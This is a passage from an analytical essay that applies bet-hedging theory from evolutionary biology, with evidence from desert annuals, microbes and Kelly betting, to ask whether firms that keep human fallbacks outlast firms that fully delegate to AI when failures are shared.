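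| Chance of failure per year | Shared failure, cautious firms lose nothing | Shared failure, cautious firms lose 20% | Independent failures, cautious firms lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 33% | 18% |
| 5% | 31% | 45% | 36% |
| 2% | 60% | 68% | 91% |
| 1% | 84% | 87% | never |
| 0.5% | 97% | 98% | never |

If a failure has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, sharing it changes which firms win only when the loss is between 31 and 36 per cent. Delegating firms win either way if the loss is smaller, and cautious firms win either way if it is larger. A fallback that prevents a loss of more than 36 per cent is worth its cost on average, so it counts as insurance in Haaland and colleagues' sense and is worthwhile even without bet-hedging. For failures this frequent, it matters more whether cautious firms escape the damage than whether delegating firms fail together. If cautious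 firms lose 20 per cent too, the loss needed for them to win rises by 14 percentage points, while making the failures independent raises it by five.

When the chance of failure is 1 per cent per year, even a total loss costs delegating firms only 1 per cent of their capital a year on average, which is less than the fallback costs. Cautious firms therefore can never do better than delegating firms if failures are independent, but they do better if failures are shared and the loss exceeds 84 per cent.

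How much it matters whether failures are shared or independent depends on how much growth the fallback gives up relative to the chance of failure, p. Write c for the gap in log growth between the types in calm years, here ln(1.10/1.08), or about 0.018. For caution to win, the loss has to exceed 1 − e^(−c/p) if failures are shared and roughly c/p if they are independent. These thresholds are almost the same when c/p is small. They move apart as c/p approaches 1, and above 1 only a shared failure can make caution win. Correlation therefore matters most for rare, near-total losses. It matters less, even for rare failures, when the fallback gives up little growth. If cautious firms grew by 9.5 per cent instead of 8, the thresholds at a 1 per cent chance per year would be about 37 per cent for shared failures and 45 per cent for independent ones.

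Many failures will reach some delegating firms and miss others. Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, model this with birds that nest in reeds. Predators take more young from higher nests, and an occasional flood destroys every nest it reaches that lies below a certain height. The fraction of the population that a flood reaches is its scope, s. If W_M is a type's success in an ordinary year and W_E the success of its members that the flood reaches, its long-run growth factor is

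W_M^(1−p) × [(1 − s)W_M + sW_E]^p.

Successes and failures are averaged within a year and multiplied across years. In simulations with up to 5,000 birds over 2,000 generations, nesting above flood level evolved when floods were frequent and widespread and each bird nested only a few times. When floods missed enough of the population, or each bird nested many times, the birds evolved to nest on the ground. High nests avoid floods but lose more young to predators, which take 40 per cent at flood level and none on the ground. For birds that nest once, the formula implies that if a flood destroys nine low nests in ten, high nesting wins in the long run only if floods come in more than about 22 per cent of years. If a flood destroys eight in ten, that threshold rises to about 32 per cent.

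The same formula shows how widely an AI failure must spread for caution to win. Assume that each delegating firm's own risk stays at 1 per cent a year and that each event strikes a random fraction of these firms, so narrower events come more often. If cautious firms lose nothing, the loss that failing firms must suffer for caution to win rises from 84 per cent when every delegating firm fails to about 90 per cent when nine in ten fail, and to 96 per cent when eight in ten do. If fewer than about three quarters fail together, caution cannot win even if the failing firms lose everything.

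Correlation also falls faster than the share of firms facing the same conditions. Starrfelt and Kokko describe a landscape in which three quarters of the plants have the same weather in any year, but the correlation within a specialist type is only one quarter. This assumes that chance decides anew each year which plants get which weather. If the same firms always fail together because they depend on one AI provider, it makes more sense to treat them as their own type, with a within-type correlation near 1.

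### The advantage of being rare

Shared failures help cautious firms most when they are scarce, because the more capital a type of firm holds, the closer the market average is to that type's own result. Suppose cautious firms hold 5 per cent of all capital when a failure destroys 60 per cent of delegating firms' capital and none of theirs. Their share rises to almost 12 per cent. If they had held 95 per cent, it would have risen only to 98 per cent.

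The loss above which cautious firms gain market share on average therefore depends on how much of the market they already have. If the yearly chance of failure is 5 per cent, this loss is about 27 per cent when they have almost none of the market and about 36 per cent when they have almost all of it. The long-run threshold, 31 per cent, lies between the two. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, cautious firms with almost none of the market gain share on average once the loss exceeds about 65 per cent, well below the long-run threshold of 84 per cent.

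For losses between 65 and 84 per cent, a few cautious firms gain share on average every year but still lose in the long run. With a loss of 75 per cent, their share shrinks by about 1.8 per cent of its size in each of the 99 calm years in an average century, and nearly quadruples in the year of the failure. These yearly changes average a gain of about 1.1 per cent, but they multiply, so after a century with one failure the share is about 64 per cent of what it was at the start. The average gain comes from histories with more failures than usual.

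Delegating firms have the same advantage when they are rare. With a 5 per cent chance of failure and a loss of 35 per cent, cautious firms win in the long run, yet delegating firms gain share on average while they hold less than about 11 per cent of the market. A small group of delegating firms could therefore keep reappearing in a mostly cautious industry. If a failure hits both types equally hard, neither benefits from being rare. A cautious firm's growth factor is then 1.08/1.10 times a delegating firm's every year, whatever their shares.

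The advantage of being rare can preserve both types if competition is local. Frank discusses a model, first proposed by Levene in 1953, in which organisms compete within many separate places whose conditions vary independently. As the number of places grows, luck averages out but the advantage remains. The business equivalent is many separate markets that have failures in different years, each keep a constant share of total capital, and mix their capital after each round of competition. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, delegating firms would settle at about 61 per cent of capital if a failure destroyed 30 per cent of theirs, and at about 11 per cent if it destroyed 35 per cent. But a failure in a widely used AI model could reach all these markets in the same year. They would then behave like one market, and one type would eventually take over.

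A firm that can choose how much risk to take may respond differently depending on its size. Lo and colleagues study two investors, one of whom wants to maximize their expected share of the pair's combined wealth. They compare this investor's best choice with the Kelly criterion, the allocation that makes an investor's own wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the rival takes slightly more risk than the Kelly criterion recommends, the investor should take slightly less than it recommends if they hold less than half of the combined wealth, and slightly more if they hold more than half.

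In the paper's numerical example, one asset doubles or halves with equal probability and the other keeps its value. An investor following the Kelly criterion puts half its wealth in each. Suppose an investor's rival puts everything into the risky asset. By the paper's formula, an investor with less than about 24 per cent of the joint wealth maximises its expected share after one round by holding none of the risky asset, while an investor with 90 per cent does so by putting about 73 per cent of its wealth into that asset. So a small firm that wants market share has more reason than a dominant one to avoid its rivals' risks.

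## How well has this been shown in living populations?

A desert annual grows for a single season. Each of its seeds either germinates at the start of the next growing season or stays dormant in the soil. A seed that germinates in a dry year may die without offspring. A dormant seed gets another chance, but it produces nothing that year and may not survive until the next. Neighbouring plants get the same rain, so the risk is largely aggregate. If a share g of a type's seeds germinates each year, each germinated seed yields Y new seeds, and a share s of the dormant seeds survives the year, the type's yearly growth factor is

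R = gY + (1 − g)s.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely and nine in ten dormant seeds survive. A rain-sensitive species yields four new seeds per germinated seed in a good year and none in a bad one. A steadier species yields three in a good year and one in a bad year, so both average two.

| Share of seeds that germinate | Arithmetic mean, both species | Geometric mean, sensitive species | Geometric mean, steadier species |
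|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| 35% | 1.29 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The steadier species does best if all its seeds germinate. The sensitive species would die out in the first bad year if all its seeds germinated, and it grows fastest if about 65 per cent of them stay dormant. So the more a species' success varies with the weather, the lower its germination fraction should be.

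### Desert annuals in Arizona

Venable (2007), in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, tested this prediction with 22 years of records on winter annuals in Arizona. He compared each species' germination fraction with how much the success of its germinated seeds varied from year to year. Species whose success varied more had lower germination fractions, as Levien, Min and colleagues (2020) recount in *Non-genetic variability*. Rainfall during the growing season drives this variation, according to the Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks*, and some species are more sensitive to rainfall than others.

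This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, because few data sets cover enough years to measure the variation. But it compares species, which differ in other ways too. In the formula above, for instance, better survival of dormant seeds should also reduce the fraction that germinates in a sensitive species.

Evidence from within one group of plants is weaker. Moeller, Eckhart and Geber found no consistent evidence of bet-hedging in 15 years of data on 20 populations of *Clarkia*, an annual wildflower. Delayed germination raised long-term fitness in only seven of the populations. So sensitivity to rain may help explain why species differ without explaining how many seeds a particular population keeps dormant.

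### What counts as proof

To show that a trait is bet-hedging, a biologist has to show that it lowers arithmetic mean fitness and raises geometric mean fitness, and that the organism could not have predicted the conditions it faced. The first two are hard to measure over a short period. *Adaptive noise* (Viney and Reece, 2013) gives an example of two individuals over four breeding seasons. One has 10, 30, 50 and 30 offspring, and the other has 15, 29, 42 and 29. The second has the lower arithmetic mean, 28.75 against 30, but the higher geometric mean, 27.0 against 25.9. It was ahead only in the first season, so a biologist who started counting a year late would have seen it have fewer offspring every season. Viney and Reece write that rigorous proof of bet-hedging, which requires measuring fitness over several generations, "is often wanting".

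Andrew Simons, an evolutionary biologist at Carleton University, reviewed the evidence in 2011 and ranked it in six categories, from least to most convincing:

1. a description of a trait that could be a hedge
2. measurements of how much the relevant conditions vary
3. evidence that the variation among individuals depends on their genotype, or has a genetic mechanism
4. measured effects of that variation on fitness
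5. an experiment in which the trait raises geometric mean fitness in a fluctuating environment
6. a match between the observed amount of variation and the amount that theory predicts to be best

*Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* compares fruit flies from Finland and Kenya. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland, and strains from the two places differ in how much individual flies vary in their attraction to light. The difference persists in the laboratory, which suggests that it is genetic. This places the study in the first three categories. The study is careful, but it falls short of showing bet-hedging because its authors only speculate that a fly's preference affects its fitness.

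Of the 100 papers that Simons reviewed, only 12 showed that the hedging trait was adaptive, according to *Bet-hedging 'key to natural selection'* (2011), a news report on the review. The share of suspected hedgers that really hedge may not be 12 per cent, because a study can be too short to show that a trait is adaptive, and biologists do not pick their organisms at random.

In *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe genetically identical algae that split reversibly into mobile and non-mobile cells. The researchers present this as bet-hedging, for which evidence had been lacking in this group of organisms.

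### Hedging or responding to cues

The main rival explanation to bet-hedging is that the organism responds to signs of what is coming. This is a form of phenotypic plasticity, in which the same genotype produces different traits in different environments. A seed that germinates only after heavy rain, for example, may be using the rain as a forecast. Similarly, a firm that adds human checks when it sees its AI's error rate rise is responding to a cue. It would be hedging if it paid for those checks through years without trouble.

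Responding to a reliable cue raises arithmetic mean fitness, so selection favours it whether the risk is aggregate or idiosyncratic. If dormancy in desert annuals were entirely a response to cues, it would not be evidence that aggregate risk selects for a costly hedge.

Simons (2014) expects bet-hedging and responses to cues to evolve together because environmental variation is only partly predictable, which makes them hard to separate in the field. Gremer, Kimball and Venable, in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, modelled germination in 12 species, allowing that a seed might time its emergence to match good conditions, a plant might spread its seeds' germination to limit the damage from bad conditions, or a species might do both. Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, point out that bet-hedging models generally predict a single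 best germination fraction for each population, so a fraction that shifts with the season's conditions is a sign that cues play some part.

The order of events can help separate the two. In the 1940s J. W. Bigger treated bacteria with penicillin and found that about one in a million survived. These survivors, called persisters, could have been reacting to the drug. Levien and colleagues describe later experiments that followed individual lineages of *E. coli* through tiny channels, exposed them to a different antibiotic, and traced the survivors back in time. The persisters had arisen at random before the treatment, so the drug could not have prompted them. Persisters grow slowly or not at all, so a population without them usually grows faster until an antibiotic arrives. This comes close to the pattern the theory describes, in which a population grows more slowly in ordinary times but is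 protected against a shock that reaches all of it.

Experimenters can also control whether a useful cue exists. *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects* describes 60 generations of nematode worms whose eggs hatched either with or without oxygen. Mothers can prepare their offspring for a lack of oxygen by supplying more glycogen, a form of stored energy. In one regime, offspring tended to face the opposite conditions to their mother, so her experience predicted theirs. In another, her experience had no predictive value. Mothers who varied the glycogen supply at random could have made the population's success vary less between generations, but this form of hedging did not evolve.

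### Why variation among offspring is not enough

Differences among genetically identical individuals are common, and many have nothing to do with hedging. Viney and Reece explain that a cell may contain only a few copies of some molecule, so chance alone leaves some cells with more than others. Making every cell alike would take extra resources, and the differences may do too little harm for natural selection to remove them, or may not affect fitness at all.

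*Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* reports that genetically identical yeast cells grew at a wide range of rates even in favourable conditions, and that the slow-growing cells were more likely to survive heat. This is the pattern expected from diversifying bet-hedging. But cells with more of a protein linked to heat survival also tended to be older, so some of the variation may simply result from ageing. The paper concludes that the pattern "might be an adaptation" to unpredictable conditions.

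The evidence from seeds is also ambiguous. If spreading risk were the main reason for producing different kinds of seed, annuals should do it more often than perennials, which can survive a bad year as adult plants. *Seasonality and competition select for variable germination behavior in perennials* (ten Brink, Haaland and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of the flora of the south-eastern United States that detected no such difference. The paper's own model offers another reason for variation. Seeds that germinate early risk dying in a dry spell, but those that survive get a head start over later seedlings. When fewer adult plants survive in this model, competition for space weakens and germination can become less spread out, the opposite of what classic bet-hedging theory suggests.

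Some studies have found no link between bet-hedging and environmental unpredictability. Annual killifish are small fish that must complete their lives before their temporary pools dry out. Their embryos develop at different speeds, which could spread the risk of hatching at the wrong time. But *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* reports that the amount of variation is unrelated to how unpredictable the environment is.

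### Evolution in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, biologists can watch bet-hedging evolve instead of inferring it from the present state of a species. In an experiment published in 2009, biologists grew 12 populations of bacteria under conditions that kept favouring new forms. At first each population adapted by mutation, with one new form replacing another. In two of the 12, a type evolved whose cells switched rapidly and at random between forms, so some cells always had the form that the next round would favour. One such type differed from its ancestor by nine mutations. The last mutation was necessary and sufficient for rapid switching, but whether it benefited the bacteria depended on the earlier ones.

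The experiment showed directly that selection can produce a diversifying hedge. But ten of the 12 populations did not evolve one, even though the experiment created unusually favourable conditions for it by repeatedly selecting against whatever form the bacteria currently had. An advantageous hedge can fail to appear because the required mutations have not occurred in the right order.

Each generation without a shock favours individuals that lack the protection, so hedgers may die out during a long calm period before they benefit from it. Raghu, Smith and Simons (2026), in *Avoiding dead ends*, tested in yeast whether rare, severe shocks leave behind lineages that cannot easily lose their protection, which could explain how hedging survives.

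The researchers evolved eight lines from heat-tolerant yeast for about 100 generations, with a heat shock roughly every eight generations. In a second phase of similar length, the same lines had a shock roughly every 50 generations. Samples from the end of each phase then spent about 150 generations without shocks. They measured how many cells survived 75 minutes at 54°C, and how fast the yeast grew in competition with a reference strain in favourable conditions.

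*Using experimental evolution to understand the persistence of bet-hedging traits* (Raghu) reports that yeast exposed only to frequent shocks lost its tolerance during the calm period, while yeast that had also been through the phase of rare shocks kept it. A likely reason is that cells that lose their tolerance can take over during a calm stretch of 50 generations, but the next shock kills them and leaves the lineages that were slow to adapt to calm conditions.

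The result shows that a protection can outlast a calm period without giving a net benefit in each generation. But the rare-shock phase included only about two shocks and always came second, so the lines that kept their tolerance had also been evolving for about twice as long. It is also unclear how long such a constraint would last beyond 150 generations.

Slower growth in good conditions is also not enough to show bet-hedging, which by definition lowers arithmetic mean fitness. In another experiment, yeast adapted to repeated heat shocks grew more slowly than its ancestor between shocks but had a far higher geometric mean fitness. If shocks are frequent and deadly enough, heat tolerance raises the arithmetic mean as well, and is then what Haaland and colleagues call insurance rather than bet-hedging.

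### How strong is the effect?

The clearest evidence comes from short-lived organisms that face the same highly variable conditions together. ten Brink and colleagues list desert annuals and animals in temporary ponds among the best-documented examples. In these settings the direction of the effect usually agrees with the theory, though the killifish are an exception. The strength of the effect varies too much to give one typical figure. In the example at the start of this section, the best germination fraction rises from 35 to 100 per cent when only the spread between good and bad years changes, and in the field delayed germination helped about a third of the *Clarkia* populations. Simons's count of 12 papers in 100 is still the best available measure of how often biologists have shown that a suspected hedge is adaptive, and some of those 12 may not have met all three conditions.

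There is even less evidence for the specific role of correlation. Venable compared species with different sensitivity to rain, the yeast experiment changed how often shocks came, and the nematode experiment changed how predictable they were. None of these studies kept each individual's risk the same while changing how many individuals shared it. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether shared shocks select more strongly for hedging than independent shocks do. For now, the claim that they do rests mainly on mathematics.

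## Do firms compete in a way that makes the biological result apply?

So far, we have used "type of firm" to mean all the firms that follow one practice. But a single firm is also a kind of lineage, since its capital this year grows out of last year's. We can reach opposite conclusions about the same failures depending on whether we treat each practice or each firm as the lineage.

In the earlier example, delegating firms grow by 10 per cent in a calm year and cautious firms by 8. Suppose each delegating firm also has a 1 per cent chance per year of a failure that destroys 90 per cent of its capital, independently of the others, and that cautious firms never fail. After a century, about 37 per cent of delegating firms have not failed, and each of these is 6.3 times as large as a cautious firm that started at the same size. The rest have failed at least once, which leaves each of them less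 than two thirds as large as a cautious firm. Delegating firms together still hold about 2.5 times as much capital as an equal number of cautious firms, so delegation gains a larger share of total capital even though most firms that delegate end up smaller than cautious ones.

If one failure had hit all the delegating firms in the same year of that century, each would have ended up smaller than a cautious firm, and their total would have been smaller than that of the same number of cautious firms. Whether or not its rivals fail too, a single delegating firm falls behind a cautious one in the long run once the loss exceeds 84 per cent, the earlier threshold for shared failures.

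An owner who has all their wealth in one firm and wants it to grow fastest in the long run should therefore judge a fallback by the geometric mean, even if the risk is purely idiosyncratic. An investor who holds equal stakes in many delegating firms, and rebalances to keep them equal, gets close to the arithmetic mean as long as failures are independent. A common-mode failure removes the protection of diversification for the investor but doesn't change the single owner's odds.

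Whether human oversight survives in an industry depends on how much capital is held by the firms that keep it, so the practice is the right unit of analysis for that question, but the firm is the right unit for asking whether a particular firm outgrows its rivals.

### Industries with few firms

Independent failures average out only if no firm holds too large a share of the total. If delegating firms hold shares s₁, s₂ and so on of their type's capital, and their results are independent, each with variance σ², the variance of the type's result is σ²(s₁² + s₂² + …). Economists use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated a market is. If three firms hold 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the capital and ten others hold 1 per cent each, the combined result of the 13 firms varies as much as that of about 3.4 equal firms.

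The table shows how much independent failures reduce the growth of delegating firms as a group if something restores the firms' shares after each year. Each delegating firm again has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing 90 per cent. In calm years, delegating firms' log growth is about 1.83 percentage points higher than cautious firms', so cautious firms grow faster overall if failures reduce delegating firms' growth by more than that.

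| Delegating firms | Log growth lost per year |
|---|---|
| One firm | 2.30 points |
| Two firms with 95% and 5% of the capital | 1.98 points |
| Two equal firms | 1.21 points |
| Five equal firms | 1.00 point |
| Very many small firms | 0.90 points |

Two equal firms get most of the benefit of averaging, while a dominant firm with a small rival gets little. If nothing restores the firms' shares, the benefit is temporary for any fixed number of firms. Their total size is at most the largest firm's size times the number of firms, and even the largest firm's growth rate eventually settles at the rate for one firm. With many firms, the benefit can take many centuries to disappear, and new firms that adopt the practice can postpone its end indefinitely.

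### Do returns compound?

Economists have long argued that markets select among firms much as nature selects among organisms. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes two versions of this argument. Winter developed the first in the 1960s, and Nelson and Winter extended it in 1982. In this version, firms fund their operations from retained earnings, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and come to dominate. In the second, firms that do badly cannot raise money from investors.

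Retained earnings fit the bet-hedging mathematics well, because each year's growth multiplies the last. But firms also pay dividends. If the owners withdraw all the profit each year, the payments add up instead of multiplying, and a bad year does no lasting damage unless it ruins the firm. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which owners who maximise the expected present value of their dividends never leave more than a fixed amount in the firm. A long enough run of losses can use up any fixed reserve, so these firms eventually go bankrupt. Maximising expected profit therefore does not maximise the chance of survival.

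Differences in how much owners reinvest can also outweigh the cost of a fallback. A cautious firm that earns 8 per cent a year and reinvests all of it grows by 8 per cent, while a delegating firm that earns 10 per cent and reinvests 70 per cent of it grows by only 7 per cent. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) prove more generally that, among firms without access to outside capital, which owners survive depends on their patience as well as their rates of return. Their model supports the claim that retained earnings drive selection, but it includes no random failures, so it does not address the extra penalty for shared risk.

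Outside capital weakens the link between a firm's own results and its growth. An investor can give a delegating firm new money after a failure, or fund one that has never made a profit. Selection then acts on investors, and a firm's growth depends on how well the investors who favour it do. If investors spread their money over many firms and keep rebalancing, independent failures matter much less, while shared failures matter as much as before.

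Well-developed financial markets could remove the advantage of caution. A market is complete if people can trade claims on every possible event, such as a payment due only if a particular AI model fails. Blume and Easley report that in a bounded economy with complete markets, which investors survive depends on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. Accurate beliefs matter because investors sell claims on events they think unlikely and buy claims on events they think likely, so those who judge the probabilities correctly hold more of the claims that end up paying. An owner without a fallback could then buy protection against the failure and survive as well as a cautious owner. Owners who underestimated the chance of failure would lose out instead.

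Such protection is hard to buy against a failure that hits a whole industry. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, observes that people mainly seek insurance against correlated risks, which are also hard to insure. When markets are incomplete, investors with mistaken beliefs can survive and grow richer, and may keep funding badly run firms.

### Do practices last and spread?

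Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be the next day, even though no traveller made an informed choice. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will be on that road instead, although no traveller has changed route.

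The example works because the travellers stay on their roads. Similarly, selection can reward a fallback only if some firms keep theirs until a failure comes. If a firm drops its fallback after nine calm years and a failure comes in the tenth, it has paid for nine years of protection and fails anyway.

Imitation copies less faithfully than heredity. Alchian argues that firms copy whatever the successful firms they observe have in common, because uncertainty makes it hard to work out the best course. Between failures, the visibly successful firms are the delegating ones, so imitation spreads delegation faster than growth alone would. After a shared failure, managers can see that the cautious firms did better and may copy them instead. An organism cannot change its genes in this way, so practices can spread or disappear much faster than biological types. If failures are independent, a manager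 who sees a delegating firm collapse may blame bad management rather than delegation.

A long record of success is also not good evidence that a practice is sound. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player. After ten years, more than a hundred pairs would still be playing, with the winner of the first toss ahead the whole time. A delegating firm with a spotless record may likewise have been lucky, and an imitator who sees only the surviving firms cannot tell whether it was.

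A firm is also unlikely to arrive at a fallback by trial and error. Alchian compares trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but cannot reach a higher one without first going down. Adding a little oversight slightly lowers a firm's profit in every calm year, so a manager who keeps only changes that raise this year's profit will remove it.

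### How many rounds does it take?

The single firm that reinvests its capital is in the position of a gambler whom John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, studied in 1956. The gambler bets repeatedly at even odds, wins with probability p, and must decide what fraction f of their wealth to stake each time. Long-run growth per round is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

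which is highest at f = 2p − 1. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, the best stake is 20 per cent, as *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* works out, and wealth then grows by about 2 per cent a round. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler is ruined by the first loss. Even staking 40 per cent makes wealth shrink slightly over the long run, although every bet is favourable.

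Kelly's formula doesn't depend on what other gamblers do. In a market, prices respond to everyone's bets, so the relevant measure is the growth of an investor's share of total wealth. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that this share has the highest expected growth for an investor who saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and divides those savings among assets according to the true probability that each one pays. If only one investor follows such a rule, that investor eventually owns everything. In their model, each asset pays in only one state of the world.

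In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 article, the economist Paul Samuelson (2011) grants that someone who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly beat him if they both play for long enough. He still rejects the rule and would rather act on his own taste for risk. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he had warned that a long series of favourable bets will almost certainly bring a large gain, but that the unlikely loss would be very large.

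Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's rule but concedes this. In his simulation, an investor makes 700 independent bets, each with an average return of 14 per cent on the stake. In 1,000 runs with Kelly's stakes, wealth grew more than a hundredfold in 166, but 130 did not end ahead, and the worst lost 98 per cent. With half the stakes, only one run grew a hundredfold and 46 did not end ahead. An investor who needs the money at a fixed date could reasonably prefer the smaller stakes.

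Samuelson's objection doesn't matter for predicting which practice will dominate an industry after many failures, because market share depends on what firms earn, whatever their owners prefer. Alchian makes the same point when he says that success rests on results, not motivation. Samuelson could have been perfectly happy with his investments while followers of Kelly's rule came to own almost all the wealth.

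Owners' preferences matter more over a few decades, because they determine which practices firms try, and selection cannot favour a practice that no firm uses. Selection can also take a very long time. Suppose that a shared failure has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year and destroys half of delegating firms' capital, while cautious firms lose nothing. Cautious firms win in the long run, because the loss exceeds the 31 per cent threshold. But if both types start at the same size, the chance that cautious firms are ahead is only 64 per cent after 20 years, 72 per cent after 50, 88 per cent after 100 and 94 per cent after 200.

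*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that the rule with the highest geometric mean can take a long time to outperform others in risky situations, including many business ventures. Biologists can observe dozens of generations of yeast in a laboratory, but a practice built around one generation of AI systems may end before its industry has had two shared failures.

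The geometric mean can still matter over a short horizon. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, model a contest between two lineages that starts from partly random sizes and ends after a fixed number of generations. If each lineage tries to maximise its chance of being the larger at the end, the strategy with the highest long-run growth rate is the best reply to itself, however short the contest. A small risk of extinction does not change this result. But against an opponent that uses a different strategy, another strategy may give a better chance of winning than the one with the highest growth rate.

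### Can a mixed industry hedge itself?

An industry can be well protected even if no firm in it hedges. Heller and Nehama give an example in which a safe choice yields 1 offspring and a risky choice yields either 4 or 0.25. The two risky outcomes are equally likely, and everyone who takes the risk in a given generation gets the same one. If everyone makes the same choice, the population does not grow in the long run, because the geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is 1, the same as the safe yield. If half the population takes the risk and half plays safe, no individual hedges, but the average is 2.5 offspring in a good generation and 0.625 in a bad one, which gives a long-run growth factor of 1.25 per generation.

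The split doesn't have to be exact. In simulations with a new pair of choices each generation, the best uniform population grew 2.1 per cent less per generation than the theoretical optimum. A population whose risk aversion was spread evenly over a suitable range fell short by only 0.14 per cent.

An industry with both cautious and delegating firms gets this extra growth only if something keeps restoring the mix, as the individuals' shared genotype does in Heller and Nehama's model. If firms instead keep both their practice and their capital, the mix is not restored. With the yields in the example, an industry that starts with half its capital in each kind of firm and has five good and five bad years does not grow, because each kind ends with the capital it started with. If something had restored the equal split every year, the industry would have grown to 9.3 times its original size.

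An investor who owns both kinds of firm could restore the split by rebalancing. An ordinary index fund would not, because it holds firms in proportion to their market value and lets those proportions drift. A large customer that always divided its orders equally between cautious and delegating suppliers would come closer, as would a regulator that required a fixed part of an industry's capacity to have a fallback.

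Firms might also maintain a mix of safe and risky choices for their own reasons. Heller and Nehama point out that the best mix would arise if every individual maximised its success relative to the population's, but they doubt that our ancestors knew what everyone else was doing. At the best mix, both choices do equally well by this measure, so no individual gains by switching. If fewer individuals played safe, the safe choice would do better than average.

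Firms can see prices and often what their rivals do. If nearly everyone delegates, a supplier that can promise delivery during a failure is selling something scarce. That scarcity helps cautious firms only if customers pay extra for reliability before the failure or switch to them during it. Blume and Easley stress that the ranking of firms by profitability can change as capital moves between them, because output and prices change too. In their examples, this can lead to endless cycles instead of a stable mix. Imitation can also move the industry further from the mix, because managers copy the firms that were most profitable last year.

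### When the winner takes most

Two separate effects can favour a steady strategy. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, separates them using the example of an animal that chooses between 5 units of food for certain and an equal chance of 1 or 9. If each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, the certain meal gives more offspring on average, whether or not other animals share the risk. The second effect is bet-hedging, which applies even when the number of offspring rises in proportion to food.

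In some markets, the first effect is reversed. If most customers go to the leading firm, a firm gains far more by moving from third place to first than it loses by falling from third to fifth. A risky practice can then have a higher expected reward than a safe one, even if the resulting product is no better on average.

Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, study this conflict in animals whose success rises steeply once they have enough energy. An animal with very little energy can stay at the same level or gamble on having slightly more or slightly less. By the paper's formula, an animal at energy level 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises its expected number of offspring by about 8 per cent if it gambles on ending at 0 or 0.2. If a whole population were at that level and shared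 the outcome of the gamble, its geometric mean number of offspring would be about 1 per cent lower than if it had not gambled. In the simulations, where energy levels varied, gamblers did worse only when animals made one or two such decisions before reproducing and both energy levels and luck were highly correlated between animals. Otherwise gambling usually spread.

The number of decisions matters because gains and losses add up within a lifetime. In a simpler version of the model, the safe option yields 1.8 and the risky one yields 0.2 or 3.8, for an average of 2. With perfectly shared luck and one decision per lifetime, the risky option's geometric mean is 0.87. It rises to 1.32 with two decisions, 1.78 with five and 1.91 with ten, which is higher than the safe option's 1.8. When the correlation between individuals was low, the risky option did better even with a single decision.

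A firm that uses AI for thousands of small decisions a year, with independent errors, is like an animal that forages every day. The firm's good and bad results largely cancel before they affect its capital. Using one AI model for all those decisions is closer to a single gamble, because a fault in the model can make them go wrong together.

Correlation also changes who wins when the whole market goes to the firm with the best result. Suppose one cautious firm always scores 1.9 and ten delegating firms each score 3 or 1 with equal chance. If the delegating firms' results are independent, the cautious firm wins only when all ten score 1, which happens once in 1,024 contests. If they all get the same result, the cautious firm wins half the time and each delegating firm wins one contest in twenty. Shared failures can therefore help a cautious firm in a market that otherwise favours risk. But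 if the delegating firms fail together only 1 per cent of the time, the cautious firm wins only 1 per cent of contests, and there may be only one contest if the market locks in its first winner.

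## Can cautious firms last until the failure comes?

A firm benefits from its fallback only if it is still in business when the failure comes. Suppose, as before, that delegating firms grow by 10 per cent a year and cautious firms by 8, and that a shared failure has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Both types start with equal shares of the market. The chance that 50 years pass without a failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and if that happens, cautious firms end up with about 29 per cent of the market. If the fallback is so expensive that cautious firms don't grow at all, their share falls to about 28 per cent in ten years.

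Cautious firms can lose share during calm years and still win in the long run. If a failure destroys 90 per cent of delegating firms' capital after 50 calm years, the cautious share rises from 29 to 80 per cent. After 200 calm years, the same failure raises it from 2.5 to 20 per cent. In the formula, even a tiny share can recover, but real firms have fixed costs, and a supplier of trained reviewers needs enough customers to keep them employed. If the cautious share falls below some minimum, the practice disappears, and no cautious firms are left to gain from a later failure.

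The table assumes that this minimum is 5 per cent of the market.

| Cautious firms' yearly growth | Share after 10 calm years | Share after 50 calm years | Calm years until share falls to 5% | Chance of that many calm years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 49% | 44% | 646 | 0.2% |
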